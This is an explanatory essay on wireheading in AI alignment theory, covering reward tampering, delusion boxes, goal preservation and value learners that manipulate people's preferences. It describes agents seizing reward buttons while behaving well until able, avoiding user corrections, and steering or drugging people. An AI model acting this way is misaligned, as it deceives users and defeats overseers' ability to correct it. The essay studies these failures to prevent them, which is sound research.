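# The very hard wireheading problem: how an agent could be aligned with values it is able to manipulate

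## What are the easy, hard and very hard problems of wireheading?

In the theory of artificial agents, wireheading means raising a measure of success directly instead of achieving what the measure stands for. An agent here is anything that chooses actions by how well it expects them to meet some standard. The standard might be a score in a game, a signal from a human supervisor or a rule in the agent's own program. In each case, the agent may be able to do well either by doing the task or by interfering with the standard.

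Suppose an agent is meant to pursue what a person values, but it can change those values and nobody can take this power away from it. The very hard problem of wireheading is to say what it would mean for such an agent to be aligned with the person without manipulating them. Abram Demski (2021) named the problem in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* and placed it after two simpler ones, the easy problem and the hard problem.

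### Rats, levers and rewards

The word "wireheading" alludes to a wire in the brain, and the usual illustration is a series of experiments on rats. In the early 1950s James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University, ran a current through an electrode in a rat's brain and noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where he had last switched the current on. He and Peter Milner then gave rats a lever that stimulated their brains. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, presented the effect as a kind of reward, and Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, described how strong that reward could be. One rat stimulated itself more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate.

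Retellings usually add that the rats forgot to eat. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to the 1954 experiments, but the best evidence for it is later and mixed. *James Olds*, a biographical memoir (Thompson, 1999), quotes Olds on a rat that had gone 24 hours without food. Both arms of a T-shaped platform held mash, but the rat always stopped at the current halfway along the right arm and never went on to the food. Olds's later survey, *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, describes a harsher test, in which rats had 45 minutes a day to eat. When they could have brain stimulation during that time instead, they gave up food almost altogether and would have starved if the experimenter had not stepped in.

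Not every rat does this. In *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, Rossi and Stutz (1978) offered sixteen hungry rats a choice between food and current. Eight neglected the food almost completely and eight kept eating, and the two groups differed in electrode position. Rossi and Stutz recorded when each rat pressed for current, then later replayed that stimulation pattern while only the food lever worked. The rats kept pressing for food much as before. So the current had not removed their hunger, and some rats neglected food because they found the current more rewarding.

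Olds suspected that the current excited cells which normally respond to ordinary rewards such as food. If so, the lever gave the rat the response without the thing that normally causes it. An artificial agent can have a lever too. In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent receives a number, the reward, as it acts, and tries to make the total as large as it can. A reward function is the rule that turns information about the state of the world into that number, and typically it is a computer program on some nearby machine. The counterpart of the lever is any action that drives the number up without the task: rewriting that program, for instance, or taking over the button with which a supervisor hands out reward. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario through which a player can run arbitrary code just by making the right sequence of moves. A capable enough agent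 could use it to set its own score. (The comparison with the rats is imperfect, since the experimenters handed them the lever and an artificial agent would have to find one.)

The target is what the user actually wants from the agent, and a proxy is a measurable stand-in for it, such as a reward signal or a person's approval. A proxy tends to become a worse measure of the target when an agent optimizes hard for it, a pattern called Goodhart's law. A utility function, like a reward function, is a rule that scores states or outcomes, but a utility agent uses the rule itself to judge its plans, while an RL agent receives the scores as a signal. Since nobody knows how to write human values down as a rule, some designs call for a value learner, an agent that starts out uncertain about the target and learns it while acting, from evidence such as a person's choices and corrections.

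### The three problems

The easy problem is that an agent might wirehead itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open questions about agents that are part of the world they act on, illustrates this with AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected sum of future rewards, regardless of what the rewards are for. Suppose AIXI's programmers press a reward button whenever it does something they like, hoping it will figure out what they want. It may well do so. But it can get more reward by controlling the button than by satisfying the programmers, so an AIXI that understands its situation will try to take control of the button, and it may behave just as they intend until it can.

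Demski calls this problem easy because it already has a theoretical answer. An agent that judges possible futures by its current utility function, rather than by the score it expects to receive later, gains nothing by tampering with that score.

That answer requires a utility function to judge by, and we have none for human values that we could install in an agent. The agent therefore has to learn what people value, which creates the hard problem, in Demski's words that "the AI might wirehead us". People's values can change, and an agent can help change them. As long as the agent has to make decisions while it is still uncertain what a person values, it may do better by its own measure if it steers the person towards values that are easy to satisfy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care about nothing except taking the drug. An agent whose task is to satisfy human preferences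 could have reason to hand it out, because supplying a drug is far simpler than supplying everything people wanted before. The agent need not have misunderstood anything to do this, since it has correctly located the values in the people, its own machinery is intact, and the people have what they want afterwards.

An obvious response is to choose a target that the agent cannot manipulate. For example, an agent that must serve the person's values as they were a moment ago cannot alter those values by anything it does now. Demski examined several designs of this type and, for each, found a situation in which the agent can manipulate the target after all. Some of these situations are outlandish (one involves time travel), and he did not claim that designers need to worry about them. It may be reasonable to assume that time travel is impossible. He was interested in them because the same difficulty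 kept coming back. The very hard problem is the hard problem with the added assumption that manipulation is possible whatever the designers do.

The assumption that an agent can manipulate a person's values is useful even to someone who thinks it is false. An agent that can't change those values might leave them alone only for that reason, so we can't infer much about its aims from its good conduct. When an agent can change them but doesn't, its restraint has to come from how it makes decisions.

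Demski thought that there is probably no perfect solution, but he still had a strong desire to "square the circle". He felt that there should be a definition of what it means to be aligned with something one could manipulate, without manipulating it, and that this definition should be "theoretically elegant and not a hack". The easy problem helps to explain what he was hoping for. An RL agent that seeks reward will keep working against each defence a designer tries, such as a reward box that punishes attempts to modify it. An agent that judges its plans by its present utility function has no motive to tamper with its reward. A clean solution to the very hard problem would also have to remove the motive to manipulate people.

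Other writers use the vocabulary differently. *Embedded Agency* counts only taking control of the reward as wireheading, and treats the drug as a case of "human manipulation". *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) lists wireheading separately from delusion boxes, which are devices an agent uses to deceive its own sensors. The researchers at Google's DeepMind who wrote about the Super Mario bug have matched their terms to Demski's. They equate the easy problem with reward function tampering, in which the agent alters the rule that scores it, and the hard problem with feedback tampering, in which it interferes with the human input that trains the rule. Delusion boxes do not fit either category.

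The match is only approximate, though, because one of their examples of feedback tampering doesn't change anyone's values: an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to write an update for itself. Their 2021 paper also treats feedback tampering as one form of reward function tampering, so readers comparing these texts have to check which act the author means.

### Pointing at values

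The easy and hard problems share a structure, which Demski describes with the use-mention distinction from the philosophy of language. "Paris is a city" uses the name to talk about a place, whereas "'Paris' has five letters" mentions the name to talk about the word itself.

Suppose an agent has a values module with a single rule, which gives one point for each diamond delivered. The agent can either deliver three diamonds, or deliver none and rewrite the module to output 1,000 points regardless. If its goal is to maximise the module's output, it predicts outputs of 3 and 1,000, so it rewrites the module. This goal only mentions the rule. If its goal is instead to maximise what the module values, it uses the rule, applying the current version to the predicted outcome of each plan. Delivering diamonds scores 3, and rewriting the module scores 0 because it produces no diamonds, so the agent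 delivers the diamonds.

Human values are not available as a module that designers could install in an agent. Programmers use the word "pointer" for a piece of data that holds the address of other data, and Demski borrows it for the small amount of information that designers could realistically give an agent in place of the values themselves. This information might be "whatever this person values", together with some method of finding out. The approach is attractive because an agent can take on that goal while it still knows very little about people. But the pointer only refers to the person's values, so if the agent administers the drug, "whatever this person values" comes to refer to the drug, and the plan scores very well. In the diamond example, the solution was for the agent to run the rule instead of predicting its output. That solution is unavailable here because the agent has only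 a pointer, with no rule to run, and it can change the values the pointer refers to.

Demski and Garrabrant call for stable pointers, which refer to values indirectly without encouraging the agent to tamper with the place where those values are located. They concede that recognizing when an agent has confused use with mention does not obviously show how to build one that uses values it does not yet know.

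### What the problem takes for granted

Several other things can go wrong when designers point an agent at human values, and Demski isolates wireheading by supposing three of them solved.

The agent must be able to identify values from behaviour. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety theorist, has argued that many utility functions fit the same behaviour, including one that reverses everything the person wants. He has also argued that preferring simple explanations does not single out the right one.

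It must also be able to translate the values into its own concepts. This difficulty is the main subject of John Wentworth's earlier essay, *The Pointers Problem: Human Values Are A Function Of Humans' Latent Variables*. In Demski's example, people may want to eliminate depression, but the agent's more detailed model contains only a set of linked conditions and no single thing that corresponds to depression.

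The agent must also be able to improve on people's limited judgement. Nobody can evaluate every option properly, so an agent that searches for whatever people would rate highest may find something that only looks good to them. Proposed remedies define the target as what people would want if they knew more, thought better or had capable help.

These problems overlap somewhat with manipulation. For example, an agent that lacks the concept of depression might settle for convincing people that they are cured. But Demski regards manipulation as mostly independent of the other three problems. An agent could infer values correctly from behaviour, translate them faithfully and reason about them better than their owners do, and still have an incentive to make them easier to satisfy, as long as it remained somewhat uncertain about them. All of this assumes that designers want the agent to learn human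 values. Some approaches to AI safety avoid modelling people at all. Demski thinks researchers neglect these approaches, and does not claim that anyone should rely on value learning.

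## How can an agent be kept from wireheading itself?

The diamond example has already shown the answer to the easy problem in outline. A reward maximiser rewrites its values module because it predicts a higher score afterwards, while an observation-utility agent judges that plan by the rule it has now and delivers the diamonds. (Some researchers dispute that trained RL agents would seek reward at all, but the argument is about agents that do.)

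Everitt and colleagues write the two objectives so that they differ in a single index. R(Sₜ; Θₜ) is the reward for the state of the world Sₜ at time t, and Θₜ stands for the settings of the reward function at that time, such as how many points a diamond earns. If the agent plans at time k and the task ends at time m, a reward maximiser tries to maximise

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ), summed over t = k+1, …, m,

whereas an agent that judges by its current function tries to maximise

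Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ), summed over t = k+1, …, m.

With Θₜ in the sum, the agent can raise its total either by changing the world or by changing the settings that will apply later. With Θₖ, later settings don't affect the total. A different Θₖ might give the agent a higher total, but Θₖ was already in place when the agent began to plan, so the agent's actions can't change it.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard gives a human parallel. He explains that he does not become a methamphetamine addict because he can foresee that the drug would stop him valuing his health and his wife. He cares about both now, so he counts that future as bad, however content he might be as an addict.

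The term "observation-utility" comes from Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), which argues that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this goal does not match human goals. The idea is older than the term, and Everitt and colleagues think Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to run into the problem, while designing a program that can rewrite any part of itself. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) explains that the program makes a change only once it has proved that the change is useful. It may even replace its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one.

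That rule protects the utility function, which helps only if the function measures the right thing. Schmidhuber's typical utility function is the expected sum of future reward inputs, so a machine can keep it intact and still pursue the inputs themselves. He remarks that in some "uninteresting environments" the best policy is to repeat one pleasurable action forever, as fast as possible, and that the machine might then delete most of its own software, including its proof searcher.

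### Rocks and diamonds

Judging by the current function also leaves open what the agent should expect of itself after the function has changed. Everitt and colleagues show how much depends on this with a small board game, in which the agent moves one square at a time and pushes objects by walking into them. The board holds one diamond and two rocks. The user wants the diamond in a goal area and the rocks kept out of it. At each step the agent receives

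Θ(diamond) × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ(rock) × (rocks in the goal area).

Each setting is either −1 or +1. It has its own square on the board and flips when the agent steps on that square. The settings start out wrong, with +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects them to −1 for rocks and +1 for diamonds. The behaviour described below is the best play for each type of agent, not the behaviour of a trained system.

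A standard RL agent sets both parameters to +1 and collects all three objects. Once they are in the goal area, it receives 3 points per step, but the same state is worth 1 − 2 = −1 under the user's intended settings.

An agent that always judges by its current settings has no such motive, but it can work against itself. For example, it may push rocks into the goal area, receive a correction, and then push them out to make room for diamonds. This is called time-inconsistency, and an agent can take it into account when planning or ignore it.

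Suppose the agent takes into account how changing its reward parameters would change its later behavior. It predicts that after visiting the user it would start gathering diamonds and removing rocks, which is a bad outcome by its current parameters. So it walks around the user, leaves the parameter squares alone, and gathers rocks. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents will try to preserve their goals for this reason. Everitt and colleagues count the detour as tampering even though the agent has not inflated its reward, because the user was relying on it not to avoid corrections.

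An agent that ignores time-inconsistency plans as if its present settings would govern all its later actions, even if those settings change. In its calculations a visit to the user changes nothing, so it has no reason to avoid one. It passes the user, has its settings corrected, and then gathers diamonds as intended. The layout helps, since the user's square is directly below the starting point and a wall blocks the way to the right. The agent has no motive to seek correction, so if the user had been in a far corner of the board, it might never have gone there.

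Each type suits a different purpose. An agent that foresees its change of goal will protect its reward function from accidents, while one that ignores the change will let the user update it. Which type designers get may depend on the learning algorithm. SARSA, a standard method, learns the value of an action given what the agent will actually do next, and Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that some versions of it naturally take the change into account. Q-learning instead assumes the agent will take the best next action, and may naturally ignore the change. Other designs let an agent plan for corrections without resisting them, either by learning the intended reward function directly or by using the reward function it would have had under a fixed, safe policy.

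### Checking for a motive

To check such claims, Everitt and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams, in which nodes represent the agent's decisions, its rewards and other relevant variables, and arrows run from causes to effects. Tampering with a node can be an instrumental goal, meaning something the agent brings about as a means to a higher score, only if the node lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. The standard agent's diagram has such a path (action → later settings → reward). The diagram for the agent that foresees its change of goal has a longer one, which runs through the agent's own later action (action → later settings → later action → state → reward). The diagram for the agent that ignores the change has no path from the later settings to the reward. These diagrams can be used to rule out an instrumental goal but not to prove that one exists, because an arrow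 means only that one thing can affect another.

Some of the missing arrows represent assumptions about the reward function. It has to be private, meaning that its settings affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties can inspect the settings, the agent may want to change them to convince those parties that it is inclined to cooperate.

The function must also be state-based, meaning that the score for each moment depends on the state of the world at that moment, not on the settings at that moment. Suppose a function gave a bonus for every step on which the diamond parameter was +1. An agent using it would have a reason to step on the parameter square even though it judged everything by its current settings.

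The agent that foresees its change of goal also requires the assumption that the settings carry no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise it might alter them to learn something useful from the user's reaction. The agent that ignores the change has no such incentive, provided it plans as if it would never observe its later settings. Everitt and colleagues accept that the assumptions will not fully hold in many contexts, and they want designers to judge case by case how much that matters.

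### The delusion box

An agent can also feed its utility function false information without changing the function itself. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, so it stops driving. The general version is the delusion box, which *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) defines as any mechanism that lets an agent directly modify its own inputs. The box takes each observation from the world, transforms it with a program the agent chooses, and passes the result to the agent.

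Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised agents would use the box, and argued each case semi-formally. For a reward-seeking agent, let rewards run from 0 to 1, let p be the agent's confidence that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it expects if the box exists but the agent doesn't use it. If the agent sets the box to report a reward of 1, its expected average reward is at least p. If it doesn't use the box, its expected average reward is at most p × r + (1 − p), which assumes perfect rewards in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, that means once it is more than about 67 per cent sure that the box exists.

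An agent that wants only to predict its inputs will set the box to produce a predictable sequence. An agent that wants to gain knowledge will not keep using the box, because it has nothing to learn from inputs it wrote itself.

The remaining agent has a fixed goal and matters most for the easy problem. It judges every plan by that goal and never alters it, so it has no motive to wirehead in the sense discussed so far. But its goal is a pattern of observations, so it programs the box to display the shortest sequence that counts as success, and stops observing the world. Ring and Orseau add in a footnote that Schmidhuber's design would not prevent an agent from using the box.

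A utility function that takes in the agent's actions as well as its observations could in principle detect that the agent had programmed the box, because its input would include that action. Everitt and colleagues prove little more than that such a function exists whenever some fixed course of action reliably does the task. Their example, on a version of the board game, gives reward only if the agent steps up, steps right and stops, and anyone who could write that function could program those moves directly.

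### Scoring the world instead of the view

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed that the agent infer a model of the world from its actions and observations, then compute utility from the state of the world in that model. He illustrates this with his dogs. He can't see them, but he is content on their behalf because he believes they are resting in the kitchen. His contentment depends on what he believes about the dogs rather than on what he currently sees, so watching a film of happy dogs would not increase it.

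He worked this out for a toy world with three on/off variables. The agent earns a point each time it correctly guesses the value of one variable, which it can never observe. That variable always copies the value a second variable had one step earlier. The agent can see the second variable unless it switches on a delusion box, which replaces its observations with ones it chooses. The second variable follows a fixed rule 99 per cent of the time and breaks it at random otherwise. With the box on, the agent could still calculate from its last real observation, but errors would accumulate and its guesses would get worse. The agent can predict this, so it leaves the box off.

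The agent keeps observing the world because accurate beliefs earn it points, but in a deterministic world, an agent with a correct model could calculate everything without observing and would lose nothing by blinding itself. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard answers that our universe is fundamentally stochastic, so no agent can stop observing it. He also concedes that his results cover particular examples and not a broad class of agents.

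Scoring beliefs also gives the agent a reason to tamper with the model that produces them. Suppose one model records 90 per cent confidence in some outcome as (0.9, 0.1), and a replacement records the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A utility function computed from these numbers would reward the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed. Everitt and colleagues apply the same remedy as before by having the agent plan with its current model as if that model would stay in use. This removes the motive to tamper with the model, but the utility function still has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly.

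Demski splits the delusion box problem into an easy and a hard version, as he does with wireheading. In the easy version, the agent's model correctly represents the box as a delusion box, so the agent sees no value in entering it. If the agent enters by accident, it gets no credit as long as it knows it has entered. The hard version arises because no agent has a perfect model of the world, so an agent may encounter what Demski calls "generalized delusion boxes", which its model fails to recognize as delusions.

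Hibbard replies to worries about bad models that they cause much simpler failures than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. That is true, but an agent has every reason to discover this kind of mistake, because it could make the agent lose things it values. A mistake that makes a delusion look like success instead raises the agent's estimate of its own achievements, and an agent that searches widely for high-scoring plans is likely to come across such mistakes.

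### A utility function to begin with

All of these remedies assume that the agent already has a function that scores the right things. This is reasonable for some tasks. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of chess, where designers can assign 1 to winning positions and −1 to losing ones.

Nobody can write a utility function for a goal like "make humans happy", and even a function that captured it would have to work with the agent's internal representation of the world, which in a neural network may be opaque to the people who built it. Reinforcement learning avoids both problems because a supervisor only has to give reward in proportion to how satisfied they are. Everitt and Hutter therefore describe a trade-off between reward agents, which are easy to direct but wirehead, and utility agents, which do not wirehead but are hard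 to direct.

Protecting the agent's utility function well can make matters worse if the function is wrong, as with the agent that walked around the user and kept gathering rocks. *Learning What to Value* suggests a value learner that considers several utility functions and weights each by the evidence for it. Designers would not have to choose the function themselves, but they would have to specify what each observation implies about which function is right. When the function is supposed to capture human values, most of that evidence comes from people, whom the agent can influence.

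## Why would an agent that is learning someone's values want to change them?

Suppose an agent has to redo Ann's yard. Ann wants either a garden or paving, and the agent considers each equally likely. A garden is worth 6 if she wants one, paving is worth 10 if she wants that, and the wrong yard is worth 0. The agent can ask Ann without penalty, and if it then does what she says, it gets 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 8 on average. It can also steer her towards wanting paving, with a penalty of 1. Whether it does so depends on how it learns and on which of Ann's wishes it serves.

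A face-value agent believes whatever Ann tells it. It asks her leading questions until she says "paving", concludes that she wants paving, and expects to get 10 − 1 = 9. But the questions changed only what Ann said, and half the time she still wants a garden, so the true average is 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.

An original-wishes agent asks Ann instead of steering her, because it serves what she wanted all along and knows that a steered answer carries no information about that. After steering her, it would still be at even odds about what she originally wanted. Its best option would then be to pave the yard without knowing whether she had wanted it paved, which is worth 4.

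A final-wishes agent tries to satisfy the wishes Ann has once the work is done. Suppose it can steer her by showing her pictures of muddy lawns until she really prefers paving. It does so, paves the yard and scores 9. It has made no mistake, since Ann now wants paving and has it.

| Agent | Expects from asking | Expects from steering | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-value | 8 | 9 | steers |
| Original-wishes | 8 | 4 | asks |
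| Final-wishes | 8 | 9 | steers |

The final-wishes agent has the hard problem of wireheading. Better inference would fix the face-value agent, because once it understood leading questions, it would stop trusting the answers to them. The final-wishes agent already predicts Ann correctly, and better predictions might only help it find an easier way to steer her. Even if it knew that she now wanted a garden, it would still prefer to steer her, because planting one would be worth 6 and steering her would be worth 9.

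### Judging by later values

A value learner can't simply use the solution to the easy problem, which was to judge every plan by the current utility function. The agent's current function for Ann's yard is an even mixture that scores a garden 3 and paving 5, whatever she later says. Paving at once is therefore worth 5, but asking first is worth only 4, because half the time the agent would end up planting a garden, so an agent that judged plans this way would never ask.

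The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that must deliver a sandwich to a customer's home or workplace and can find out which for a small penalty. The drone's current goal gives equal weight to both places, so it gains nothing by that goal from finding out. To deliver the sandwich sensibly, it has to judge its actions by the utility function it will have after finding out.

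Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, named the failure to do this the naive "Cake or Death" problem, after an Eddie Izzard sketch. His agent is unsure whether it should bake cakes or kill people, and it can either bake one cake or kill three people.

Judging actions by the agent's later values solves the naive problem but creates a more sophisticated one. Suppose the agent predicts that the answer will be "cake" if it asks. It would then make one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays evenly divided between cake and death, causes three deaths and scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it avoids the question. If cakes were easier to produce, it would give up some utility to get the answer. Armstrong called this motivated value selection, because the agent's present values influence which values it acquires.

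The agent may not need to use threats. Armstrong suggested that it could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, or word its questions ambiguously. In the trolley problem, people tend to judge pulling a lever that diverts a train onto one person differently from pushing someone in front of it. An agent that is supposed to generalise from simple cases could also present whichever version produces the answer it prefers.

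*Value learners & wireheading* proposes a quick test for any such design, which is to work out whether the agent would gain expected utility by pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains. The final-wishes agent would, if pressing the button took few enough resources.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

A general account of when a learner has this motive came from Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They studied agents that learn a reward function and pursue it at the same time. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and a history h is a complete sequence of actions and observations. The learning process gives each candidate reward function R a probability P(R | h) after each history. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

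V(π) = Σ P(h | π) × P(R | h) × R(h), summed over all histories h and all candidates R.

The agent can raise V by bringing about a history that scores well under R, or by bringing about one that makes an R that gives higher scores seem correct.

The running example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which to be, and that parent's answer settles the question. Banking yields a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker", and medicine yields 1 if it is "doctor". This can be any of three kinds of learning, depending on what the child believes about the parents.

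First, suppose the child believes that the parents agree but doesn't know on what. Asking either of them then uncovers a fact that was settled beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues call such learning uninfluenceable. Formally, there must be probabilities P(R | μ) that depend only on the environment μ and satisfy

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over all environments μ.

Here, an environment is a complete rule for how the world responds to whatever the agent does, including what each parent would say if asked. The agent's history affects the learned reward function only by providing evidence about which environment the agent is in.

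Now suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". It can choose its own reward function by choosing whom to ask, and so the process is riggable. A process is unriggable if the expected reward function,

Σ P(h | π) × P(R | h) × R, summed over all h and R,

is the same for every policy, and remains so from any point in the history onwards. The sum is a weighted mixture of reward functions. In Ann's case, asking produces an even mixture of the garden rule and the paving rule, while steering produces the paving rule alone. The face-value agent and the final-wishes agent therefore both have riggable learning processes. Armstrong and colleagues liken riggability to an incentive for feedback tampering, the DeepMind researchers' name for the hard problem.

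Finally, suppose the child thinks that each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The process is unriggable, because each answer is equally likely whichever parent the child asks, but it is still influenceable. In an environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", the child's choice of whom to ask determines which career is correct, so the correct career can't be a fact about the environment alone.

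In one chess example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it may swap the two reward functions without swapping sides. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent has an incentive to swap them, because it would then be rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

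Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If we are allowed to enlarge the set of possible environments without changing the agent's predictions, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history. Both processes lead to the same best behaviour.

The reward functions in the substitute process can be strange, though. In one version for the independent parents, the reward function for the environment where both say "banker" is one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function. The theorem also applies to the chess agent, so there is an uninfluenceable process under which it would still lose on purpose. Making the learning process uninfluenceable stops the agent from changing the target, but designers still have to choose the right one.

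### Worse by every candidate

A riggable agent may choose an action that is worse under every reward function it is considering. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because it gets 10 − 1 = 9 that way and only 1 by asking the father. But asking the father scores one point higher under both the banker function and the doctor function.

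The final-wishes agent does the same with Ann's yard. It gives up 1 point to steer her and then lays paving. Steering her changes only which rule applies, and it lowers the score under both rules. The same paving without steering would have scored 10 instead of 9 by the paving rule and 0 instead of −1 by the garden rule.

An agent that maximises V with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice. With a riggable process, whether it does depends on the reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every riggable process, one can replace the reward functions, while keeping the structure of the learning, in a way that leads the agent to make such a sacrifice.

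They also trained agents with Q-learning on a four-by-three board. Money was one step north of the starting square, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east, and each step reduced the reward by 0.1. In one version the mother always said "banker" and the father always said "doctor". The agent learned to walk to the mother and back before taking the money, for a reward of 9.5. Going straight to the money would have scored 9.9 by the banker function. The mother's answer was fixed, so the agent had nothing to learn from it, but the banker function became the agent's own only after she answered.

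In another version, both parents always said "doctor", and the agent learned to avoid them and take the money. Because it had asked neither parent, it still gave each function a weight of one half and credited itself with 4.9, although it had earned −0.1 under the doctor function. The experiments are tiny, but they show that an agent can rig the learning process by checking needlessly or by refusing to ask.

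### Keeping expected beliefs fixed

Nobody who reasons consistently can expect evidence to move their beliefs in a particular direction. If I expect to be more confident of something tomorrow, I should already be more confident today. Armstrong's 2015 paper carried this over to values, in a condition he named conservation of expected ethics. For every utility function u and every action a,

E[P(u is correct | a)] = P(u is correct).

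The left side is the probability the agent expects to assign to u after the action, and the right side is the probability it assigns to u now. Asking Ann moves the probability of paving from 0.5 to 0 or 1 with equal chance, so its expected value stays at 0.5. The face-value agent's leading questions always move it to 1, which breaks the condition.

Armstrong found that this wasn't enough, because some statements mix facts with values. Suppose the cake-or-death agent can make three of one thing and one of the other, and will learn which is which before it acts. If it stays undecided about values, it will make three of whichever is easy and score 1.5. Now suppose a reliable source would tell it that the right thing to make is whichever is hard. It would then make only one and score 1, so it has a reason not to listen. The statement applies equally to cake and death, so the probability of each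 remains one half and the condition holds.

To fix this, Armstrong required the equation to hold given any fact h, such as "cake is easy". He conceded that it wasn't clear how to design an agent that meets this condition, and that the condition might be too strong to be useful. He then considered agents that are indifferent to changes in their values.

A year later, Everitt and Hutter built a version of the first condition into their value reinforcement learner, which treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. The agent makes two predictions about the reward r in any state s. B(r | s) is the probability that its sensor will report r, and C(r | s) is the probability that r is what the state deserves, given the agent's beliefs about the utility function. An action is allowed only if

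B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward and every state the action might lead to. It follows that the agent's expected belief about the utility function after the action equals its belief before. The agent can still learn from the reward that actually arrives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to a fridge: deciding to look inside shouldn't inform me that there is milk, but seeing the milk should.

They give a chess example with two possible rules. A loss is worth −1 under the ordinary rule, which the agent thinks is two-thirds likely, and 1 under a perverse rule. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. Without the constraint, the agent does best to lose deliberately and set its sensor to always report 1. Only the perverse rule fits a reward of 1 after a loss, so the agent becomes certain of that rule and scores 1. The constraint excludes this plan because the sensor is certain to report 1,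 while the agent's beliefs give that reward a probability of only one third. Losing is then worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

The constraint does allow some tampering. In the chess case, the agent could jam the sensor at 0, since that favours neither rule, but it has no incentive to. Everitt and Hutter proved their result for an agent that acts once and receives one reward, and left longer tasks to later work. They also left open how to give an agent beliefs B and C that agree whenever the sensor works properly.

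The same test would stop the face-value agent. Leading questions make Ann certain to answer "paving", while the agent's beliefs about her give that answer a probability of one half. But Everitt and Hutter assume that the correct utility function is independent of the state, C(u | s) = C(u), so nothing the agent does can change which function is correct. This assumption is false for the final-wishes agent, because what Ann wants is part of the state the agent brings about. If its model includes that fact, the agent predicts that a steered Ann will both say "paving" and want it. These predictions agree, so the constraint allows the agent to steer her.

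### Learning the target directly

The original-wishes agent didn't need a rule against steering Ann, because steering was a bad way to find out what she wanted and a waste of effort. Everitt and colleagues call this approach direct learning. The agent tries to maximise the intended reward function itself, and treats what people say and do only as evidence about it.

The best-known design of this type appeared in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out a reward function from behaviour, and the cooperative version makes this a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ is a set of parameters that describe what the human values. Only the human observes θ. Since both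 players gain when the robot acts in line with θ, the human has a reason to teach and the robot to learn, and the designers don't have to add either as a separate goal.

Everitt and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to work out what a direct learner would do to its evidence. They adapt their three assumptions about a reward function's settings to apply to people's answers, and conclude that the agent's only possible instrumental goal for the answers is to make them more informative about the intended reward function. In the game with rocks and diamonds, a direct learner that knows it can trust the user goes to the user as soon as possible. Wanting information can also be dangerous, and Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates the user.

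The agent also has to know what each answer is evidence for about the intended reward function. It never observes that function, so it can't learn this from experience, and the designer has to specify it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested deriving it from the assumption that people pursue what they want more or less rationally, with better actions more likely than worse ones. That assumption doesn't describe the answers of someone the agent has misled. If the designer of the original-wishes agent left leading questions out of the model, the agent would treat steered answers as honest and behave like the face-value agent. Everitt and Hutter had already warned in their 2016 paper that straightforward versions of inverse reinforcement learning were open to this problem.

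*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) later gave a faster way to solve the game that also allows for humans who are not perfectly rational. But the human still knows the parameters from the start. A better account of how people express their values helps an agent infer θ, which the final-wishes agent could already do.

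### When the target can change

In the definition of the cooperative game, θ is "static", and Everitt and colleagues restrict their analysis to a fixed task. A direct learner cannot tamper with the intended reward function "by definition", as they put it, because their diagram has no arrow from the agent's actions to that function. If steering really changes Ann, and the agent is to serve what she wants afterwards, the diagram needs that arrow. This creates the path action → what Ann wants → reward, so changing Ann may be an instrumental goal however well the agent interprets her answers.

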